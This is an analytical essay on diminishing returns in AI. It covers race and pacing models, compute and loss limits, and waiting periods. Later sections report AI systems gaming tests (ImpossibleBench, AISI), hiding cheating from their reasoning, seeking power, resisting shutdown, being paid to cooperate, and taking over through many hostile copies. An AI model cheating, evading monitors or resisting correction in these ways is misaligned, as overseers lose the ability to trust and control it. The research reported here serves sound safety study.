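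Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team leads the next by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by dropping to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The second team's threat to cut corners makes the leader cut corners, even though the leader always wins.

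With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.5 between rivals gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. If diminishing returns bring rivals closer together and change nothing else, they make the race more dangerous. But they may also reduce enmity by making losing less painful, because a slightly worse AI is still worth having. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.2 as the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent. The effect of the gap also depends on how much capability a team gains by skimping on safety. If skimping adds less capability too, a team with a small lead has no more reason to skimp than a team with a large lead had before.

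When teams know each other's capabilities, adding more teams raises the chance of disaster. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, if enmity between teams is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, that chance is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. With two teams, it falls to 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell when slightly less safety would let it win.

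Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, and the first AI built determines the whole outcome. Real developers can watch their rivals for years and change course, which gives them a reason for restraint that the model leaves out.

### Running ahead and then waiting

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously respond to each other by choosing how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe, at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable company is above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up. The companies care only about profit. Developing at full speed makes a company's profit grow at a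 rate α, and its rival developing at full speed reduces that growth rate by a smaller amount, β.

Two companies could both race forever, or they could follow a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In pacing, the company that is behind develops at full speed. The leader moves ahead by a distance it chooses, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with the safe limit, both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader moves ahead because a lead is profitable, and it stops when more profit no longer justifies more risk. But if the companies begin too far above the safe limit, waiting for safety research would take so long that they keep racing. An agreement that would have held if they had started earlier can then fail.

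Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes during a race. Each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this value, pacing isn't stable, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does. A company that slows down while its rival races reduces its growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this second value, permanent racing isn't stable, because a company gains by holding back for a while even if its rival is determined to race. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable.

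The table shows the results of these formulas for three invented cases. All three assume that safety research moves at half of full speed and that the hazard is constant above the safe limit.

| Case | α | β | Pacing can last if the hazard is at least | Permanent racing is unstable if the hazard exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies mostly profit from being better | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The same, with half the returns | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
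| Companies mostly profit at each other's expense | 2 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Halving the returns to development halves both values, so the companies can hold back at a level of danger where they would otherwise have raced. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that diminishing returns discourage races.

When two companies profit mostly at each other's expense, they gain almost nothing if both race, so even a slight risk makes it worthwhile for both to hold back. But slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the danger is extreme. At nearly every level of risk, the two companies might both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Agreements are therefore more valuable, and mistrust more harmful, when profits depend on being ahead of a rival.

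Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide their progress until they release a model. A company that secretly breaks the agreed pace builds a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. If the hazard is below the lower of the two values, no agreement to pace can last, however fast the companies detect a breach. If it is above the higher value, pacing can last whatever the delay. Between the two values, pacing can last only if breaches are detected quickly enough. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and the same speed of safety research, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Raising the hazard by half therefore makes the maximum delay about seven times as long. The absolute numbers mean little, because a discount rate of 3 is far from any real company's if the unit is a year.

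They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay. A company that sees its rival speed up can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages the rival from speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can use it only to judge how many corners to cut.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

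In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long each country in a pause would have to respond if the other secretly broke it. In his main example, one country is six months behind the other when both stop developing stronger AI. Both continue safety research, pay to monitor each other, and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

The follower can advance through its own research and by learning from the leader, and at first about 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader. As it closes the gap, there is less left to learn, so a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In this case, diminishing returns to copying give the leader extra time.

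That time shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because more computing power lets a secret sprint make the same progress sooner. After a 24-month pause, the sprint would take 5.74 months. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter a breach, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.89 months.

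If both countries verifiably commit to more safety research, cooperation can last until month 25.5, because the agreement becomes more valuable and a breach less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, almost twice as long as the longest of these periods. A pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or stronger commitments to safety research.

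Diminishing returns also make the agreement in Gan's model last longer. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months while compute doubles every six months. If research capacity grew as fast as compute and the other starting values stayed the same, the agreement would last at most half as long. Limiting the growth of compute during the pause would also help the agreement last longer.

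But an agreement is harder to police between countries that are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries have equally capable AI, a country that cheats has no gap to close, and the agreement holds only if it would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Whether diminishing returns help therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months is still decisive.

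Gan's dates are only illustrative. He takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and makes assumptions about how much each country values the agreement. He also assumes that at any point during the pause, the leader would need to sprint for 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the agreement fails sooner.

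He finds that if the leading country sets a monthly ceiling on risk while the follower keeps racing, the leader's own AI becomes safer but the risk to the world rises. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own.

### Limits based on loss

In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to discuss such restraint for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objected that nobody knew what pacing would involve. That is a serious weakness, because nobody can detect breaches of a rule that doesn't say what counts as a breach.

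Pachocki proposed a more definite rule when he published OpenAI's loss figures in November. Developers would agree on limits, using pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A developer can get around a limit on training compute by finding better algorithms, but better algorithms also lower the loss, so the developer would reach a loss limit sooner.

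Kaplan welcomed the idea but replied that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, since it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives one of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

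Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The strength of the push would depend on the returns to reinforcement learning. Accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the compute used, so making up for a blocked pretraining run would take a lot of compute. But OpenAI raised its models' scores for almost three years while their loss barely changed, so models can improve a lot without breaching a limit on loss.

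A developer could also cheat on the measurement. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as training on data that makes a model predict the test text badly without making it less capable. To catch such tricks, auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. In the breach condition, a measure that developers can manipulate lowers the chance of detection, and diminishing returns don't raise it.

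Even with honest measurement, a limit has another problem, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. While the limit holds, developers keep finding better algorithms that they can't yet use in full. A developer that breaks the limit can use all of these algorithms at once and jump close to where it would have been without the limit. At the growth rates in Gundlach's model, better algorithms and cheaper chips mean that a constant budget buys about 15 times as much effective compute after two years. Using all of it would cut the developer's reducible loss by about a third, slightly more than the tenfold breach at the start of this section, without any increase in spending. The temptation to break the limit grows with time, as it does in Gan's model.

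Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a flawed limit would delay the most capable models, and developers could improve the rule later. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms too. They also think further training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, the limit would come too late to prevent AI from automating its own development. Kaplan would address this by tracking not only loss but also the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

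### Six weeks and fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

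In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these steps achieve. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when the training run begins and make up most of the lost time.

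A waiting period has more effect because it delays every new model, and the delays add up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to look further ahead. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

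If the newest model is only slightly more useful for research than the last one, a developer loses little by leaving it idle for two weeks, so it has little reason to break a promise to do so. But keeping that promise also does little to slow AI development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, although a share price can rise for many reasons. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver needs to stop.

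The more a measure would slow AI progress, the more developers would gain by breaking it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, down from 64 percent in its example, and that independent auditors verify how they use it. The paper roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

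Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of what a company would gain by cheating. If a company under the cap secretly doubled its research compute to 30 percent and kept its research labour the same, its software would improve about 37 percent faster. It would gain more if it used some of the extra chips to run AI researchers. Diminishing returns keep the speedup well below double, but a company improving 37 percent faster than its rivals would still gain more than four months on them in a year. Diverting that many chips would also be harder to hide from an auditor than using a new model a few days early.

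Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to respond to competition from other countries. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

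### Expecting a threshold

A developer deciding whether to cheat has to act on what it believes it would gain. In the earlier case, where earnings follow accuracy, a breach adds only $1.5 billion. But suppose the developer also thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ten times the compute would take its model past some threshold, such as doing AI research without people, and that being first past it would be worth $1 trillion. The expected gain rises to $51.5 billion. Deterring the breach now requires an 84 percent chance of detection instead of 13 percent, even though the scaling law is the same and the developer still thinks it unlikely that its model would pass the threshold. One belief that could have this effect is that AI might improve itself with accelerating returns, and experts' estimates of that chance differ widely.

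An agreement can weaken well before AI reaches a level of capability at which racing pays better, if companies expect to reach that level. Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to companies whose profits needn't grow at a constant rate. As long as the hazard never gets so high that a company would stop racing on its own, permanent pacing is stable only if both companies prefer it to racing at every later level of capability. If they expect racing to pay better at some level, neither can credibly promise to pace forever. They might still agree to pace until then, but each would try to anticipate when the agreement would end.

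Beliefs about returns can also change faster than an agreement does. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved from 2023 to late 2025, and a developer who saw those figures might have agreed to give up further pretraining because it seemed nearly worthless. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, so the same developer would now think it had given up a great deal. Publishing such figures helps others notice a breach, but it can also persuade them that breaking the agreement would benefit them.

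Confidence that returns diminish doesn't always make a developer or government more cooperative. If it expects AI to level off before becoming dangerous, it sees less to gain from racing but also less to fear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lower profits from progress make it easier for companies to pace development, while a lower hazard makes it harder. If the hazard is constant, halving both it and the profits leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. In Gan's model, a country that sees little danger would also gain less from an agreement, so it would pay for less monitoring. Agreements are easiest to keep when both sides expect little advantage from a lead but still think racing could end in disaster.

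## Do diminishing returns make AI systems less likely to cheat or seek power?

Diminishing returns can make AI systems less likely to cheat or seek power, but only under conditions that people often overlook, because the term has two meanings. It can mean that extra ability achieves less and less, or that extra resources are worth less and less to whoever gains them. Either can be true without the other. For example, a poker player who can't get any better may still want a second million dollars as much as the first, while a beginner with a lot to learn may want only enough to pay the rent.

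Hanania's argument that a clever machine would see a takeover as hopeless is about what ability can achieve. But how poor the odds must be to deter a system depends on how much it values what it would gain. If a system values a million times as many resources a million times as much, it will accept very poor odds.

### Why most goals favour gaining resources

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from changing their goals. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. A machine that makes paperclips needs metal and energy, a machine that cures diseases needs laboratories, and neither can do its work if someone switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

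*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalizes the idea by measuring an agent's power as how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose a goal gives each possible end state a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the best one it can reach. An agent that can reach only one end state gets 1/2 on average. With two it gets 2/3, with three 3/4, and with n it gets n/(n + 1).

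Power measured this way has diminishing returns, since the third option adds 0.083 and the hundredth only 0.0001. But that doesn't stop agents from seeking it. If switching off leads to one end state and staying on leads to 99 others, then even though the last few options add little power, staying on is better for 99 percent of goals.

The tendency has exceptions, and an appendix to the paper gives a small example in which the action that brings more power is best for fewer goals. The argument also concerns ideal agents with goals drawn at random, whereas developers try to train particular goals into their systems. The argument is a reason to expect power-seeking from a capable system whose training went wrong, but it doesn't show how likely that power-seeking is.

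### How concave utility changes a gamble

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to each outcome. A consistent agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Utility is concave in a resource if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

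Suppose an AI system can comply with its instructions and receive 1 unit of resources, or try to seize 1,000,000 units. The attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The system does better to gamble if

p · u(1,000,000) > u(1)

The table shows how high p must be for the gamble to pay, for three utility functions and three levels of pay for complying.

| Utility of x units | Pay of 1 unit | Pay of 9 units | Pay of 99 units |
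|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.0001% | 0.0009% | 0.0099% |
| ln(1 + x) | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 90% | 99% |

A system with linear utility will gamble even when its chance of success is one in a million, and paying it 99 times as much barely reduces its willingness to do so. A system with concave utility is far more cautious, and modest pay is far more effective at discouraging it from gambling.

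How much protection this gives also depends on whether utility has a ceiling. The logarithm in the second row has no ceiling, so the required chance of success falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent if the prize grows from a million units to a million million. The function in the third row can never exceed 1, so the requirement stays at about 50 percent however large the prize is. The difference matters because control of the world's resources would be an enormous prize.

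Concavity makes a system less willing to take risks, but all three systems still prefer more resources to fewer, and each would take the million units if it could do so without risk. A more capable system has a higher chance of success, p, so its gamble is less risky. With the third utility function, a system complies only if it receives more than about p/(1 − p) units for doing so. That threshold is 1 unit when p is 50 percent, 99 units at 99 percent and about 1,000 at 99.9 percent.

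Concave utility therefore gives the least protection against the most capable systems. It would help more if diminishing returns to ability kept even the best system's chance of success well below certainty, as Barak and Edelman expect in long-term strategy. With a 10 percent chance of success, a system with linear utility would still gamble, but one with the third utility function would not.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

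In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that developers train AI systems to value resources in this way. They are concerned about misaligned systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. Such a system has little to lose by rebelling, because its developers will change it or shut it down if they notice its goals. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money largely as it likes. But a system with linear utility and a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for not rebelling, and might not believe anyone who promised that much.

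They recommend a utility function with a ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly further dollars lose their value. With α = 0.01, the first $100 brings the system 63 percent of the way to the ceiling, and $460 brings it 99 percent of the way. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than a 50 percent chance of $100.

Now let p be the chance the system gives its rebellion, and q the chance it gives to receiving the promised payment. If it gets nothing otherwise, the payment needed to keep it cooperating is

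x = −ln(1 − p/q) / α

In Thornley and MacAskill's example, p is 50 percent and q is only 51 percent, and a payment of about $394, or a wage of about 10 cents a day, is enough to get the system to cooperate. If the system trusts its developers more and q is 99 percent, the payment is about $70 when p is 50 percent, $240 when p is 90 percent and $460 when p is 98 percent. The payment stays low until p is almost 99 percent, and once p reaches 99 percent, no payment is enough.

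The training wouldn't have to be precise. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the system would be almost risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, but about $3.94 million would still be enough to keep it from rebelling at the original odds. That is roughly $1,000 a day, and Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent work would be worth more.

Developers could also buy things that a misaligned system would otherwise withhold, such as safety research or an admission that its goals differ from theirs. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower a system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A system with linear utility would want almost 2 percent of the universe for solving it, while one with α = 0.01 would accept $1.99.

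Too much risk aversion can leave a system willing to cheat, even if it deters the system from seizing power. Given a choice between a 51 percent chance of earning $394 and a 99 percent chance of getting away with stealing $10, a system with α = 0.01 takes the honest option, but a much more risk-averse one steals the $10. Most cheating on tasks resembles the theft more than a takeover, because it offers a small gain and is fairly likely to succeed.

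### Objections to risk-averse AI

Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment wouldn't restrain a system that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed. They hope that less powerful systems, which could still be paid to cooperate, would help align later ones. That plan requires enough time between the arrival of the weaker systems and the stronger ones. A risk-averse system could also accept wages for now and rebel once its chances of success had improved.

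A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the proposal would remove warning shots, since a system that rebels only when it is sure to win never makes a failed attempt that might alarm people. The reply was that a system could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would serve as a warning without the damage. This is plausible for researchers, who could then study the system, but politicians might take a failed takeover more seriously than a laboratory's report that its model had accepted payment to reveal its misalignment.

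Payment also works only if the system believes it will be paid. Developers control nearly everything a model sees and often test models with invented scenarios, so a model has reason to doubt an offer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest making real payments, building a public record of them, and reserving a channel that developers never use for false offers. Small payments make this easier, because a company can keep a promise of 10 cents a day many times. The same preferences protect against outsiders who try to hire the system, since it would choose $394 from its developer over an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it trusts the outsider less.

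Risk aversion could also be dangerous when combined with the wrong goal. A system that cared only about human welfare and was extremely averse to bad outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining their utility function with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with the goal of following instructions within limits, which is closer to what companies now aim for.

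Finally, a system that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation could pretend to be risk-averse until its developers released it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple enough for a system to learn before it is capable of such deception. They also point out that developers need not get the rest of its goals right. For example, a system that wants paperclips is tolerable if it is risk-averse enough about them to find a small, safe income attractive. These are reasons to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

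### From small bets to enormous ones

Developers can't train a model to decline a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it behaves the same way in large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option in about 2 percent of hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. After the researchers trained it on examples of cautious choices in low-stakes gambles, the rate rose to about 70 percent. Two other methods raised it to 52 and 39 percent.

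Some of the caution carried over to prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, a striking result for such simple training. But a 70 percent cooperation rate is far too low for a safeguard. A model that made ten such choices independently would cooperate in all ten only about 3 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't yet reliable.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character instead of demonstrating choices. They wrote short first-person statements, for example that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value "for me", and trained four models to behave as if they always had those statements in front of them. One test question gives a model $70,000 and offers two bets. The first has an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000, and the second has a 78 percent chance of winning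 $890,000. Losing either bet costs the whole $70,000. The second bet is worth nearly 50 times as much on average, but a model with the intended preferences takes the first.

When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. With Google's Gemma models, however, the older methods did at least as well as character training, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down bets it should have taken. All four models also showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards. This could be a problem if it encourages cheating, which often brings a quick reward but damages trust later.

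Without such training, models seem to be moving towards linear utility. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens in a game and a smaller certain amount, to find the amount at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which counts as perfect risk neutrality in their test. Newer models appear to calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so the trend isn't an inevitable result of greater ability.

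These experiments all used hypothetical prizes. A model that treats a question about tokens as arithmetic may behave differently when it can obtain real resources. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether its answers predict cheating or attempts to evade control.

### Satisfying a wish for high scores

Some unintended preferences may already be easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen's Redwood Research essay, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, considers a model whose main preference is for a high score on each task. If only dishonest work reliably earns that score, this preference puts the model in conflict with its developers. They could avoid this by giving the model nearly the full score whenever they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

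Mallen compares a model's wish for a high score to hunger, which good people also feel, although most people would steal if they had no other way to eat. A model guaranteed a high score could concentrate on doing the task properly. This would be most useful in safety research, where people have trouble telling good work from work that only looks good.

A satisfied model might also put in less effort, though developers could test for that before using the method widely. A greater danger is that satisfying the harmless preference would leave a harmful one as the main influence on the model's behavior. If a model's unintended preferences were 90 percent about scores and 10 percent about gaining power, giving it the scores would leave mainly the preference for power.

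It is also hard to find out what a model wants. When Mallen ran the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it finished the task, and Mallen paid the money. Such answers might be accurate, or the model might have learned to say what developers like to hear.

### When honest effort stops paying

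Diminishing returns can make cheating less or more attractive. A system that scores 98 percent honestly can gain at most two points by cheating, but one whose honest score has stalled at 10 percent could gain 90.

Suppose full marks are worth 1, honest work earns h on average, and a cheat earns full marks unless the developer detects it, in which case the system loses F. Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below

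(1 − h) / (1 + F)

If the penalty for being caught cheating is as large as the reward, a 1 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a system that would score 98 percent honestly. The chance needs to be 45 percent if the system would score 10 percent honestly, and 50 percent if the task is impossible.

A model can learn to cheat without making any such calculation, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of its training attempts and is rewarded every time. If half its honest attempts succeed, cheating accounts for about 2 percent of the rewarded attempts. That share rises to about half if 1 percent of honest attempts succeed, and to 100 percent if none do.

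Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed an early version of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a second model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Gao's team used a large rating model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then trained a language model to get high ratings from the smaller models. The smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings, which stood for true quality, rose more and more slowly and then fell.

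When they used the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest imitation score, true quality followed the formula

R = d · (a − b · d)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, and a and b are constants. Each further step adds about a − 2bd, so returns diminish from the start, reach zero at d = a/(2b) and are negative after that. The language model had no plan to deceive anyone, but once the real improvements had run out, further optimisation favoured whatever the imitation scored too highly.

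Greater ability raises h on any given task, which should make cheating on that task less attractive. But people also give more capable models harder tasks. A model with a 20-hour time horizon still fails half of all 20-hour tasks, just as its predecessor failed half of its one-hour tasks. If tasks get harder as fast as models improve, the incentive to cheat need not shrink.

### Tasks with no honest solution

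In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when honest work can't succeed. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to alter the tests. A model could pass a task only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

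On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large programs with many files, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when a single test was wrong and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter tasks from LiveCodeBench with a single wrong test, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

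Some of the findings fit the idea that models cheat when honest work stops getting results. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. Letting them stop and report the problem to a person cut the rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Instructions also had a large effect. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent when told to stop and explain any faulty test.

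Every task was impossible, so the benchmark can't show how much less the same models would have cheated on tasks they could do. It also counts only successful cheats, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. This may partly explain why more capable models seemed to cheat more.

Zhong and colleagues also asked other language models to detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the shorter tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. If the penalty equals the reward, a monitor must catch at least 50 percent of cases to deter cheating on an impossible task, so some of those monitors would catch too few on large programs.

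### Do more capable models cheat less?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) measured how often models tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests, rather than how often the cheating succeeded. AISI used an automated monitor, backed by human checks, to look for forbidden actions. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate neither clearly rose nor clearly fell with capability. AISI concludes that training methods matter as well as ability. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

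When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Developers who want to deter cheating by making detection more likely therefore can't rely on models to confess.

AISI warns that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. Greater ability would then weaken the temptation to cheat on a given task by raising the reward from honest work, but strengthen it by lowering the chance of getting caught.

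A more fundamental remedy would be to train models not to cheat. AISI expects this to be difficult because researchers had reported cheating in leading models more than a year earlier and it has persisted. Developers shouldn't count on cheating to disappear by itself as models improve.

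## Which dangers remain even if ability levels off?

If AI never becomes much more capable than the best human experts, no single machine will be able to outthink all of humanity. But this ceiling would not limit how many copies run at once or who can use them, and human experts can already do enormous damage.

### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022), who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower us by outnumbering us. He assumes that a model takes far more computing power to train than to run. Suppose it takes 10^30 operations to train the first system that can do any job a person does at a computer, and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to work at human speed. The computing power used for training could then run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's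 own estimate is several hundred million, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions.

If each copy needs the same computing power, the 10^26 operations that are enough to train most of Anthropic's recent models would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. A developer could run more than that, because 10^26 operations spread over a year would use only a small part of its chips.

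Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would find ways to stop people from switching them off, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by hiding their activity on a company's own servers. Having many rival systems would not protect us if they sided with one another. But Karnofsky supposes that the systems are hostile and work together in order to ask who would win, so his argument gives good reason to worry about a large population of hostile AI systems but no reason to expect that AI systems will be hostile.

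### How much a large team adds

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents add speed but much less intelligence. A thousand agents can work on a thousand separate problems at once, but on a single hard problem they have to coordinate, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. Naam finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow, and may stop altogether. He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He wants more data and expects to revise his view as it comes in.

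*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by Toby Ord in which ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. If that held at every size, a million agents would do as well as one agent with between 700 and 16,000 times as many tokens. Accuracy often rises only with the logarithm of the tokens used, as it did for o1, so the returns to adding agents diminish further. Teams can still save time. In Ord's example, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent, but each used only half as many, so they could finish in half the time. Ord had hoped that adding agents would help even less, because teams this effective make an intelligence explosion more likely.

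How people organise the agents also matters. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35 percent of them, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a system that worked in phases solved 78 percent. Simpler systems tended to stick to one line of reasoning, while the phased system explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. With only 23 problems the exact figures are uncertain, but better organisation evidently helped on hard problems as well as saving time.

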